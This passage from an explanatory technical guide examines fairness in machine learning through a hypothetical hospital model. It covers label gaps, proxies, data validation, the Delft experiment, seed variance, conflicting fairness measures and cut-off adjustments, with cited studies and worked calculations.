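When the researchers changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, this measure rose on nearly all their datasets, though barely on one about reoffending. A high value can mean that labels are wrong, but it can also mean that the labels are right and the features are less informative about group B.

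Removing the protected attribute from the features does not stop a model from using it, because other features, known as proxies, may stand in for it. For example, postcode and preferred language together may reveal ethnicity. To measure how strong the proxies are, the team trains a model to predict the protected attribute from the other features and calculates its AUC.

In the same paper, the researchers tested how strongly incorrect labels and proxies affect a finished model. They changed 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, left the test labels alone, and measured the gap in true positive rates. The table gives their results for eight combinations of dataset and attribute, in order of proxy strength. Each gap is the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's.

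| Dataset and attribute | Proxy strength (AUC) | Label gap | Gap in true positive rates | Same gap after changing 20% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Adult (income), marital status | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Crime in US communities, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Adult (income), sex | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
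| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Compas (reoffending), ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Folktables (employment), ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For the two datasets with the weakest proxies, the gap did not change significantly even when the researchers changed all the positive labels. A model can hardly learn to treat a group worse if it can't recognise the group. An early check is therefore most worrying when it finds both doubtful labels and strong proxies. Removing the strongest proxy greatly reduced unfairness by marital status in Adult but had almost no effect in Folktables. X-rays have no column to remove, since the image itself reveals the patient's sex.

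The paper also suggests that, when labels are biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of the training data. The evidence for this is weak, because most of the differences are smaller than their standard deviations. A better-supported warning is that the measures have no thresholds, so a team can use them to compare datasets but not to pass or fail one.

Label quality also affects later attempts to correct unfairness. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) found that standard fairness corrections can increase inequality if they ignore differences between groups in label accuracy. Its experiments used artificially corrupted labels, so they show that this can happen but not how often it does in practice.

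### Adding a group check to automated data validation

Companies that retrain their models often can't have people inspect every new batch of data, so they automate the inspection. Hundreds of product teams at Google used the system that Zinkevich and colleagues describe, and it checked several petabytes of data a day. It works in four steps:

1. The software computes statistics for each column, such as the share of missing values, the range of the numbers and the frequency of each category.
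2. It drafts a schema, which is a list of the properties that the data should have, and engineers correct the draft. The hospital's schema might require every record to contain an age between 0 and 120 and a ward from a fixed list.
3. It compares each new batch with the schema and with other batches.
4. It alerts the engineers to any mismatch, and they repair the data or update the schema.

The public version of the validator can also compare training data with the data a model receives in use, according to the documentation from TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine-learning software. Through such a comparison, one team at Google found that a text feature was in lower case in live data but in mixed case in the training data. The model had been treating the same word as two different values, and correcting this measurably improved the model.

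None of these standard checks is about fairness, and checking one column at a time can miss a serious change in how groups differ. Suppose next year's 1,000 records again include 800 patients from group A and 200 from group B, and 280 patients again have label 1, but now 256 of them are in group A and 24 in group B, instead of 240 and 40. The base rate has risen from 0.30 to 0.32 in group A and fallen from 0.20 to 0.12 in group B, so the gap has doubled. The validator doesn't flag this change because the group column and the label column each have the same frequencies as before.

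The remedy is to compute the statistics separately for each group, which engineers call slicing. The hospital could then set a minimum number of records per group and limits on the difference in missing values and the change in the label gap. notebook.community's *Drift Detection with TensorFlow Data Validation*, a worked example on land-cover data, already uses slicing and sets an alert threshold of 0.05 for one feature's distribution.

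A threshold of 0.05 would be too strict for the hospital's label gap. With groups of this size, chance alone would change the gap by more than 0.05 between two batches more than a quarter of the time. A threshold of 0.09 would cut false alarms to about 5% and would still detect the doubled gap, though only barely.

### How certain the gap is

The label gap is uncertain mainly because group B is small. The standard error of a difference between two rates comes from the rate and size of each group:

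√(0.30 × 0.70/800 + 0.20 × 0.80/200) = √(0.00026 + 0.00080) ≈ 0.033.

The 95% confidence interval is −0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.033, or about −0.16 to −0.04. Group B makes up a fifth of the records but accounts for three quarters of the variance. Adding 200 records from group B would narrow the margin from 0.064 to 0.050, while adding 800 from group A would narrow it only to 0.060.

This interval covers sampling error only. The 20 unrecorded cases in group B would make the real gap zero, which lies well outside it.

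The hospital can also use the method in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* to estimate how large a gap an accurate model would inherit from this source of data. Let m(x) be the share of all patients with features x who need a visit, regardless of group. The gap is the average of m(x) over patients in one group minus its average over patients in the other.

An obvious method is to fit a model of m(x) and average its predictions in each group, but the averages then contain the model's errors. In the paper's simulations with decision trees, this method understated the true gap on average. Targeted learning, a general statistical technique, corrects for such errors.

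1. Divide the records into two parts. On the first part, fit one model for m(x) and another for e(x), the probability that a patient with features x belongs to group B.
2. On the second part, average m(x) over the patients in group B.
3. For every patient in the second part, including those in group A, subtract m(x) from the label and multiply the result by e(x). Add up these products, divide by the number of patients in group B, and add the result to the average.
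4. Do the same for group A and subtract one estimate from the other.
5. Calculate how strongly each patient affects the final figure. The standard deviation of these effects, divided by the square root of the number of patients in the second part, is the standard error.

In symbols, the estimate for group B is

(1/n_B) × Σ [e(x)(y − m(x)) + b × m(x)],

where n_B is the number of patients in group B, y is the label, and b is 1 for patients in group B and 0 for the rest. Suppose the second part contains 100 patients from group B and m(x) averages 0.23 among them. If the weighted errors add up to −2, the model has overestimated need among patients who resemble group B, and the corrected estimate is 0.23 − 2/100 = 0.21.

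The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the two fitted models. If either model is right, the estimate approaches the true value as the data grow, but the confidence interval requires both models to be reasonably accurate.

The researchers tested the intervals on simulated data with a known gap. For each setting, they drew 1,000 training sets and compared targeted learning with an ordinary interval for a fitted model. The targeted learning interval contained the true gap more often in every setting of the main simulation. When the source had no gap, enlarging the evaluation set could make the ordinary method worse, because its interval narrowed around the gap that one fitted model had by chance. In a harder simulation, neither method reached 95% coverage with the smallest training sets.

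On the Adult data, the estimated gap between men and women in the probability of a high income was 0.180 (interval 0.170 to 0.191). In a dataset on US law students, the gap between white and other students in the probability of passing the bar exam was 0.192 (0.172 to 0.212). The method can also estimate equal opportunity before a team chooses its final model, because m(x) replaces the missing predictions. So far it handles only two groups and two outcomes. It also treats the recorded labels as true, so it would not find the hospital's 20 patients either.

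### The Delft experiment

A data fairness metric would be most useful if a team could use it to learn something about a model before training it. Shome and colleagues tested whether this is possible on five public datasets, using one protected attribute at a time.

| Dataset | Subject | Records | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Credit risk | 1,000 | Age, sex |
| Compas | Reoffending | 6,167 | Race, sex |
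| MEPS | Medical care | 15,675 | Race |
| Bank | Telemarketing | 30,488 | Age |
| Adult | Income | 45,222 | Race, sex |

This gave eight pairs of dataset and attribute. For each pair they trained four types of model: logistic regression, decision trees, random forests and AdaBoost. They trained and evaluated each of the 32 combinations 50 times, for a total of 1,600 rounds. In every round they calculated the statistical parity difference and the disparate impact ratio, first on the training labels and then on the model's predictions for the test records. They converted all values to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher values mean more bias.

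The researchers then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the data metric and the model metric. This correlation is 1 if the two always rise together, −1 if one always falls when the other rises, and around 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

For the main test, the researchers needed training data whose fairness changed from round to round, so they trained on random samples of the full training set. Smaller samples differ more from each other, but very small ones produce poor models. They therefore looked for the smallest sample size at which accuracy was still close to that of a model trained on the full set. Performance differed significantly in most cases with 50% samples but stayed close with 60% samples, so they used 60%.

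The correlations were mostly positive with these 60% samples but mostly weak with the full training set. As the sample grew from 10% to 100%, the correlation fell in the great majority of cases. Pooling the rounds from all ten sample sizes again gave mostly positive correlations. In a last test, the researchers varied the number of features, starting with three and adding one at a time. They found no clear link, which is unsurprising because the data metric uses only labels and groups, so changing the features doesn't affect it.

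Shome and colleagues conclude that a check before training can reveal a biased data collection process before a team spends resources on training. They also propose using the check to warn of changes after release. They advise teams that are experimenting with features to test both before and after training.

### How much the correlations support

The main correlations compare random samples from the same dataset. If the people who collected the Adult data had left out most high-earning women, all 50 samples would share that fault. A correlation among the samples shows whether small random differences in the labels carry over to the predictions, but it doesn't show whether the metric can detect a fault in the dataset as a whole.

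Those differences are very small in the larger datasets. In Adult, about 31% of men and 11% of women have the positive label, a gap of 20 percentage points. By the usual sampling formula, that gap would typically vary by only about 0.4 percentage points across random 60% training samples. Models respond even to changes this small, but a real change in how a hospital collects its data could be many times larger.

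Shome and colleagues suggest that the link weakens with more data because models with enough data can avoid some of the bias in the labels. The sampling design also offers a simpler explanation. Two random training sets that each contain 75% of the records share three quarters of their contents on average, while 60% samples of two such sets share only 45%. The data metric therefore hardly varies between full training sets, so it can't correlate strongly with anything. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

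The paper also treats a negative correlation as a sign that predictions are less biased than the data. This is a mistake, because correlation shows the direction in which two figures move together, not how large they are. If the data gap in three rounds is 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 and the model gap is 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28, the correlation is −1, although the model is far more biased than the data in every round.

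Pooling results from different sample sizes can also mislead. Both metrics run from 0 to 1 and count only the size of a gap, so chance gaps in either direction look like bias, and small samples tend to produce high values. Both metrics may then be high in small samples and low in large ones, even if neither helps to predict the other among samples of the same size.

The main test contains 64 correlations, one for each of the 32 combinations on each of two metrics. At the 5% level, about three would be significant by chance. The researchers did not correct for this and say they relied on general trends. That is partly reasonable, since a few chance results could not make most of the 64 positive. But the correlations are far from independent, because the two metrics use the same pair of rates and the four types of model learn from the same data.

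Near the end of the full paper, Shome and colleagues write that the practical application of their analysis "remains unclear". The two-page version in the conference proceedings leaves out this sentence and the one about multiple comparisons, so its readers would come away with more confidence than the full text supports.

### Equal labels and an unfair model

The full paper also contains the stronger claim that models "cannot manifest bias" against a group if the training data are unbiased. The hospital can test this with a different set of patients, in which 30% of each group need a visit and the labels are correct. The model finds 80% of the patients who need a visit in group A and 60% in group B.

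| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 800 | 200 |
| Label 1 (needed a visit) | 240 | 60 |
| Label 1, and the model selects the patient | 192 | 36 |
| Label 1, and the model misses the patient | 48 | 24 |
| Label 0, and the model selects the patient | 56 | 26 |
| Patients selected in all | 248 | 62 |

The label gap is 0 and the disparate impact ratio on the labels is 1, so both data metrics have their ideal values. Yet the model misses 20% of the patients in need in group A and 40% in group B. It selects 31% of each group, so the two Delft metrics also show no disparity after training, and only comparing the groups' errors reveals the problem.

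A model can easily have less useful information about one group than another. For example, the number of earlier admissions may be the best predictor of need, but many patients in group B may have had those admissions at another hospital that does not share its files.

The claim could be defended by counting data with poorer features for one group as biased. That is a reasonable use of the word, but a label gap of zero would then no longer show that data are unbiased. The Separation Difference might detect the poorer features, since an auxiliary model would also separate patients in group B less well. However, it requires a round of training, which the simple label check was supposed to avoid.

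Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied image recognition in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, using two collections of photographs, one labelled with objects and one with actions. They removed pictures until each label was about equally common for men and women. They then used a program to predict the gender of the person in a picture. From the labels alone, it was right about 53% and 54% of the time in the two collections, close to the 50% expected by chance. From the outputs of a model trained on the balanced pictures, it was right 63% and 75% of the time.

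Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled details are responsible. If children often appear in cooking scenes and appear more often with women than with men, a model can associate women with cooking through the children. Part of the difference may come from the method, because the guessing program received yes-or-no labels in one case and the model's more detailed scores in the other. *DPA* (2024) isolates the effect more cleanly. Its experiment used 288 pictures for each combination of gender and the presence or absence of a sink, and altered single pixels to add a hidden clue. The resulting model associated men with sinks even though the labels were balanced.

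Shome and colleagues also think predictions are unlikely to be more biased than the training data. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) had already found the opposite in both image collections it tested, and bias increased most where the training data were most skewed. Wang and colleagues note that in one collection, women appeared cooking twice as often as men, and trained models predicted cooking for women three times as often as for men.

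Unfairness can come entirely from a choice made after the data are ready. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) reduced one measured increase in bias from 0.040 to 0.001 by changing only the cut-off at which a model predicted "man". Similarly, in the law-school data in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, the gap between groups grew from 0.192 in the average probability of passing to 0.228 after a cut-off of 0.5 turned the probabilities into yes-or-no decisions.

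### The case for checking early

These counterexamples show that a model still needs testing after training, even if its data passed the earlier check. A bad result before training is still useful. It can reveal a problem that later tests miss, because a test set drawn from the same records contains the same wrong labels. In the hospital's original data, the label gap was −0.10, but the model satisfied equalised odds exactly, so a team that looked only at errors would have found nothing to investigate. The label gap gives the team a reason to ask why group B seems to need fewer visits, and it might then discover the 20 patients whose need nobody recorded. Group B may also be healthier, but no calculation on the labels can establish whether it is.

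Experiments that alter the source on purpose give better evidence that data metrics respond to a biased source. In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025) started with a large set of faces labelled by expression. They created 66 versions with different proportions of women or white people and trained a model on each. Three repetitions gave 198 pairs of dataset and model, all tested on the same pictures.

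In some versions a group was rare or common among all the faces, and in others only among certain expressions, such as when more of the happy faces were women. The second kind of imbalance corresponds to the hospital's label gap, and measures of it had rank correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with the models' unfairness. Measures of overall group size had almost no correlation with unfairness across the full set of experiments, although some correlations were strong when the researchers varied only group size. The study covers one collection of faces and one type of model, and many of its imbalances were extreme, so the correlations could be weaker in ordinary data.

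The type of model also affects bias. In *Faces of Fairness*, Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025) compared seven models on the same task and found the least bias in two older designs and the most in two newer ones, even though the newer ones were often at least as accurate. Checking the data before training can't reveal that difference.

The results on changed labels allow a rough comparison across sources, which the main Delft test lacked. In the earlier table of eight combinations, the rank correlation between the label gap and the original gap in true positive rates is 0.79. This is promising, but it is based on eight points, two of them from the same dataset. There are also significant exceptions. Adult's label gap by sex is wider than Compas's by ethnicity, but its gap in true positive rates is less than half as large.

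This evidence is enough to justify early checks, since counting labels by group takes seconds and the team can still correct its data collection. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* recommends assessing data quality, fairness and privacy before training for this reason. Nobody can yet predict from a label gap how a particular model will behave. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how models change during training, argues that there is no theory for predicting a model's behaviour from its data, so fairness corrections remain trial and error.

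No direct replication of the Delft experiment appears to exist. Shome and colleagues wanted to test data fairness metrics in real systems next, but their 2026 notebook study was on another subject. A stronger test is now possible. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) assembled 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute to compare methods for reducing bias. Calculating the label gap and the model gap for each combination would show whether the link holds between sources. FairPrep, the benchmark in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, already computes both Delft metrics.

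## The experimental phase: training models and testing them by group

In the experimental phase, the hospital uses its labelled records to build a model. It prepares the features, trains and tunes several candidates, tests them and picks one, usually repeating this cycle many times. Each step can change how the model treats the two groups, even if the labels stay the same.

### Preparing the features

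Before training, developers delete or fill in incomplete rows, turn categories into numbers, rescale measurements and drop features that seem uninformative. Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, measured how such steps affect fairness. They collected 37 pipelines, each a series of preparation steps ending in a model, and examined 69 of the steps. For each step, they trained the pipeline with and without it, or with a substitute if the pipeline could not run without it, and compared the predictions for each group.

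One step in a pipeline for the German credit data kept only the highest-scoring features, which changed the prediction from good to bad credit for 1.1% of women and 3.6% of men. Without its preparation steps, the pipeline favoured men by 11.7 percentage points; with them, the gap almost vanished. A developer who saw only the final figure would not know that one bias was offsetting another, and might later delete the feature-selection step as unnecessary.

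Other steps increased unfairness. In a pipeline that predicts who survived the Titanic, the developer had extracted titles such as Mr and Mrs from passengers' names, which gave the model an almost direct record of sex. Rescaling the features had opposite effects on fairness in two credit pipelines that used different types of model. Because the effect of a step can vary between pipelines, a team has to measure it in its own.

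Biswas and Rajan (2021) found that deleting incomplete rows introduced bias, and that filling the gaps with an average did better. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) found that deletion was the fairest on average, and that filling gaps with the most common value or with values from similar records was the least fair. The studies used different techniques and datasets, so both findings may hold. The hospital should try each method and compare the results across groups, especially if deletion removes far more of one group than of the other.

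The choice of features seems to matter more than the number of records. Zhang and Harman (2021), in *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness*, found that adding features improved fairness by 38% on average and also improved accuracy. Adding training records did not improve fairness, and could reduce it when the features were insufficient. This makes sense for a hospital whose files omit group B patients' admissions to another hospital. Ten thousand more such files would not help, but a data feed from the other hospital might.

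### Training and tuning

A learning algorithm normally minimises the average error over all records, and four fifths of the hospital's records come from group A. Suppose a change to the model lowers the error rate by 1 percentage point in group A and raises it by 3 points in group B. Per 1,000 records, that is 8 fewer errors in group A and 6 more in group B, so the average error falls and the algorithm keeps the change. Developers should therefore record each group's error during training as well as the average.

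The type of model also affects fairness. In the 2025 experiments on missing data, random forests, which combine many decision trees, were the fairest on average and logistic regression was the least fair. There was no clear trade-off between fairness and accuracy across the model types.

Developers then tune each candidate model by choosing settings that the algorithm does not learn, such as the depth of a decision tree. They usually look for the most accurate combination, but they can include fairness in the search. According to *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), Chakraborty and colleagues were among the first to do this, and they reduced discrimination without losing accuracy.

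Tuning for accuracy alone has no predictable effect on fairness. In *FairPipes*, Molinier, Temple and Perrouin (2024) trained seven types of model with and without tuning. They then altered the protected attribute in the test records, for example by shuffling its values between people or giving everyone the same value. Tuning made some types more sensitive to these changes and others less. Support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary, were the least sensitive, and perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, were the most. This test can reveal direct use of the attribute, but it can't rule out discrimination, because a model that ignores the attribute may still infer the group from proxies.

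The hospital should compare settings on a validation set, a portion of the records that it doesn't use for training or the final test.

### Testing by group

For the evaluation, the hospital calculates each candidate's rates by group, as in the first worked example, along with their margins of error.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) criticises the common practice of comparing one fairness figure with a fixed limit. This produces false alarms in small groups and can miss real gaps that fall below the limit in large ones. Ferrara proposes tests that suit the size of the group. For large groups, the test compares the gap with its standard error. Small groups need a Bayesian estimate, which gives a range of plausible gaps. Some groups are too small for any verdict, and their result should be reported as "unknown".

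The danger grows when there are more than two groups, because the standard software measures the difference between the highest and lowest rates. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested models on the Compas reoffending data. The test set of 1,235 defendants included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One model had an equalised odds gap of 1.000, the worst possible value, but the gap was 0.296 when those eight people were excluded.

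### Why the measures conflict

A second difficulty is that fairness measures can conflict, even when the groups are large. The hospital's original model satisfies equalised odds but fails statistical parity. A nurse who receives the list of selected patients might instead want to know the model's precision, the share of selections that are right, which is 192/248 = 77% in group A and 32/48 = 67% in group B.

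The model makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups, but fewer patients in group B have label 1, so wrong selections make up more of that group's list. If b is the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision / (1 − precision) = (t / f) × b / (1 − b).

Here t/f = 0.8/0.1 = 8 in both groups, so the right-hand side is 8 × 0.30/0.70 = 3.43 in group A and 8 × 0.20/0.80 = 2 in group B. These values correspond to the precisions of 77% and 67%. If t and f are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, precision has to differ unless the model makes no false selections. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017, and Narla cites it as a reason to report more than one measure.

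The hospital could equalise precision by reducing the number of patients wrongly selected in group B from 16 to about 9, while still finding 32 of the 40 in need. The false positive rate would then be about 0.06 in group B and 0.10 in group A, so equalised odds would not hold.

When base rates differ, a team that calculates every measure after testing can therefore always find one that an imperfect model fails, and often one that it passes. The hospital should choose its main measure before it sees any results and write down why. If the worst outcome is that a patient in need goes without a visit, it should compare true positive rates. Precision matters more if staff treat a selection as evidence of illness, or if a wrong selection could cause serious harm, as with surgery. Selection rates are useful when the labels are doubtful, because the hospital can calculate them without labels.

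Doubtful labels can also make the three conditions seem to conflict when they don't. Counting the 20 unrecorded patients in group B makes the base rates equal, so it becomes mathematically possible for a model to satisfy all three. This model serves group B worse than group A because it misses more of the patients in need and its precision, now 34/48 = 71%, is lower. The hospital should check whether the difference in base rates is real before accepting a conflict as unavoidable.

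### When the test set has the same fault

A random test set of 250 records would contain about five of those 20 patients, still labelled as not needing a visit, so the model would appear to find 8 of the 10 group B patients who need one. A larger test set would make the hospital more confident in this figure without correcting it.

Peng and colleagues argue that random splitting generally carries the bias of the training data into the test data. They propose testing on comparable people instead, using a version of propensity score matching. Medical researchers use this technique to compare treated and untreated patients who were equally likely to receive the treatment. In their version, a program looks for pairs of similar test records from different groups and sets aside the unmatched records.

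In the Adult income data, 19% of the test records could be matched with a record of the other sex. When only these records were used, the gap in selection rates fell from 19 percentage points to 0 and the gap in true positive rates from 23 to 3, while accuracy rose from 83% to 91%. Over eight combinations of dataset and attribute, matching changed average accuracy by about 1% but cut the gap in true positive rates by 58%. Peng and colleagues conclude that the choice of people in the test set affects fairness results far more than accuracy.

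That conclusion is sound, but matched pairs may not be a reliable way to measure a model's fairness. The gap in selection rates fell to exactly 0 in all eight combinations, which looks like a result of the matching itself. The procedure appears to match people on scores from a model that predicts the outcome, whereas an ordinary propensity score would estimate which group a person belongs to. Two people with almost the same predicted outcome will nearly always get the same decision, so pairing them equalises the selection rates whether or not the model is fair. Matching also doesn't correct any wrong labels.

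Evidence from a different source is more useful. Narla describes a 2026 study of hiring by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled data to equalise the groups' base rates. The result appeared to reach parity on the usual measures, but audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%. In audit studies, researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in a sign of the applicant's group. If the hospital's phone check covered a random sample of discharged patients, their answers could also serve as independent test labels.

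### Repeating the test before choosing a model

The hospital must also find out how much of a result is due to chance. Many algorithms start from random values and process the training records in random order. Developers can fix these choices with a seed, a number that determines the random sequence, but this does not make training perfectly repeatable. When software splits a calculation across many processors, it may add the numbers in a different order each time, and small rounding differences then grow during training.

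Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, measured how much fairness varies between identical training runs in image recognition. They trained each of 27 techniques 16 times with the same data, settings and seed. In the worst case, the gap in positive predictions between women and men ranged from 27.3% to 39.9% across the 16 runs of one technique. With another technique, the disparity was 17.9% in one run, below a limit of 20%, and 20.4% in an identical run. These are extreme cases, and on some measures the runs hardly differed.

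A single run can also make a useless correction look effective. In one comparison by Qian and colleagues, a corrected model scored 6.1% on a measure of added bias in one run, while an uncorrected model scored 7.8%. Averaged over 16 runs, the corrected models scored 8.7% and the uncorrected ones 7.4%. The researchers also surveyed 32 conference papers on fairness and found that only about a third used repeated runs.

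Random choices during training affect small groups more than large ones. Ganesh and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced most of the resulting variation to the order of the training data. Models were less certain about under-represented groups, so the last records used in training could easily change their predictions for those groups.

Models trained with different random seeds can have nearly the same overall accuracy but different gaps between groups. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recogniser with six seeds, and separately varied how strongly it compressed the sound. In the balanced part of the experiment, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. For gender and age, compression mattered more. On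 speech similar to the training data, the six models' error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points, so a team looking at that test would have thought the models interchangeable. Doubling the training data to 960 hours and making it more varied reduced the effect of the seed but did not remove it.

Ginjala and colleagues turn their measurements into a rule for comparing models. If the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation σ, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. At the 95% level, the gaps of two models must differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × σ = 2.77σ. For their ethnicity gap, measured as the spread of error rates divided by the overall error rate, σ was 0.108 and the minimum difference was 0.30. Averaging k runs of each model divides this minimum by √k, so nine runs would reduce it to 0.10. These figures are rough because six runs give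 only an approximate σ. A hospital would have to estimate its own.

A simple logistic regression gives nearly the same model every time it is trained on the same records, so the hospital would mainly need to repeat the random split. Peng and colleagues used 20 splits, and Shome and colleagues ran each of their combinations 50 times. The hospital can then choose between candidates by their average accuracy and average gap, along with the spread of each. It should keep one set of records out of all these rounds for a final test of the chosen model, because the fairest result among many candidates is partly due to luck.

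Rerunning a finished model changes its predictions much less than retraining it does. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) kept trained models fixed and changed only the arithmetic that computed their predictions, on four tasks including hospital readmission. Switching one language model to a faster, less precise number format changed 41 of its 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another. No pass or fail verdict changed in the main tests.

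Heavier compression had larger effects. When Zhang and Chu ran a bigger language model with 8-bit numbers, it selected 54% of people instead of 45%. Its gap between the sexes fell from 0.057 to 0.042, which brought it under the limit of 0.05. The sampling error was large enough that the model could have either passed or failed, and the researchers do not conclude that compression makes models fairer. The result is a reason to test a model in the form in which it will run.

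Repeating an experiment with different random seeds measures chance variation but can't reveal a bad rule. *Fairness Theatre* repeated its analysis of student warning systems with 20 seeds. In every run, a fairness correction for students' residency changed exactly 706 predictions, all for international students. The method chose the smallest group as the one to help, regardless of what the model predicted. After the correction, the system predicted success for 77.3% of the international students who did not succeed, so it would have offered those students no support.

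### Three places to correct unfairness

If a gap remains after these checks and the hospital considers it unjust, the hospital can change the training data, the training objective or the finished model's decisions. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes methods of each kind.

Reweighing, a common method of adjusting the training data, gives records more or less influence so that group and label become independent. A record's weight is its group's share of all records times its label's share, divided by the share of records with both. For a patient in group B with label 1, this is 0.20 × 0.28/0.04 = 1.4. The other patients in group B get 0.9. In group A, patients with label 1 get 0.93 and the others get 1.03. The weighted base rate is then 28% in both groups. Other methods alter features or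 create artificial records. None of these methods can identify incorrect labels.

The hospital can change the training objective from prediction error alone to prediction error plus λ times a measure of unfairness, where a larger λ gives fairness more weight. In adversarial debiasing, a second model predicts each patient's group from the first model's predictions, and training penalises the first model whenever the second is correct. These methods require access to the training process, which a hospital usually lacks if it buys its model from a vendor.

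**The cut-off.** If the finished model produces scores, the hospital can set a different cut-off, or decision threshold, for each group. In the example where the model found 80% of patients in need in group A and 60% in group B, a lower cut-off for group B would find more of that group's patients in need, but would also lead to more unnecessary visits. The hospital can do this with a model it bought, but it has to know every new patient's group. Some methods also choose at random between two cut-offs, so two patients in the same group with the same score may get different decisions.

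### Adjusting cut-offs in eight evaluations

Narla tested the last approach in September 2026 using ThresholdOptimizer, a program in the Fairlearn software library that looks for group-specific cut-offs that satisfy a chosen fairness condition. Narla applied it in eight evaluations, covering domains such as reoffending, income, bar exams, loans, medical care and school results. Each evaluation used two or three types of model, for a total of 21 model-domain pairs.

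When the program aimed for equal selection rates, the result depended on the initial gap. The program reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 pairs that started above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of the 4 that started below 0.05. The other three pairs, from medical survey data, started between 0.05 and 0.2. The table gives the gap in selection rates for some of the pairs. The last column gives the results when the test was repeated either without groups of fewer than 30 test records or with cut-offs chosen on separate records.

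| Subject and model | Before | After | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, gradient boosting | 0.351 | 0.030 | – |
| Reoffending, logistic regression | 0.545 | 0.714 | 0.385 to 0.187 without small groups |
| Income, gradient boosting | 0.302 | 0.373 | 0.302 to 0.078 without small groups |
| School results, random forest | 0.235 | 0.363 | 0.235 to 0.007 with separate records |
| Medical care, random forest | 0.089 | 0.253 | 0.086 to 0.037 with separate records |
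| Consumer loans, gradient boosting | 0.024 | 0.018 | – |
| Farm loans, gradient boosting | 0.009 | 0.031 | – |

These checks overturn all five failures among the 14 pairs with a large gap. Four came from the reoffending and income data, where a few people determined the highest or lowest rate. The fifth came from choosing the cut-offs on the model's own training records. A random forest fits those records almost perfectly, so its scores there don't reliably predict its scores for new people. But for the other two types of model, choosing the cut-offs on separate records gave smaller improvements than using the training records in all four cases that Narla checked.

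Two of the eight evaluations use the same 18,692 records, because Narla could not download one law-school dataset and replaced it with another that was already in the study. Counting the two evaluations as one changes the result from 9 of 14 to either 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which is kept.

The finding about nearly fair models is weaker. It comes from four pairs, all concerning loans. The gap grew in three of them, two of which are for farm loans, where the groups are types of business. The increases are small, from 0.005 to 0.016, from 0.009 to 0.031 and from 0.018 to 0.019. A gap close to zero has little room to shrink, so almost any change will widen it. The results are a reason to leave a nearly fair model alone, but they don't show that correcting one does serious damage.

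A smaller gap may also hide a worse system. One model for consumer loans predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the adjustment the ratio was 0.97, but the share of borrowers predicted to default had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. Part of this change has nothing to do with fairness, because the program was also designed to optimize balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on positive and on negative cases, and the original models were not. Narla did not test cut-offs chosen for balanced accuracy without a fairness condition, so the study can't separate the two effects.

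### How often corrections work

The earlier comparison by Chen and colleagues covers far more methods but a narrower range of data. They tested 17 versions of 12 correction methods on eight tasks, drawn from the same five collections the Delft researchers used. Fairness improved significantly in 46% of the scenarios, predictive performance fell significantly in 53%, and both got worse in 25%. No method achieved the best compromise between fairness and performance in more than 30% of the scenarios.

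Narla's 9 of 14 can't be compared directly with the 46% from Chen and colleagues because the two studies counted improvements differently. Chen and colleagues counted only statistically significant improvements, over several fairness measures and regardless of the initial gap, while Narla counted any reduction in the one measure that the program was trying to reduce. In Chen and colleagues' study, the share of scenarios with better fairness ranged from 24% to 59% depending on the measure. In image recognition, Qian and colleagues found that 15 of 22 correction methods made at least one measure of bias worse.

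The hospital's original model has a gap of 0.07 in selection rates. This falls between Narla's two limits, a range where the only evidence comes from the medical survey data. In that data, the adjustment helped two of the three models, and it helped the third once the cut-offs were set using separate records. Adjusting this hospital's model would also make it violate equalised odds, which it now satisfies according to the recorded labels. The hospital should first phone patients to check those labels, since the answers could change which gap needs correcting.

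## The production phase: why a released model needs continuous monitoring

Every test so far used past patients whose labels the hospital already had. In the production phase the model selects new patients, and the hospital learns only later, if at all, which of them needed a visit. Good test results also become outdated. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and ways of recording data change.

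### Why a failing model keeps running

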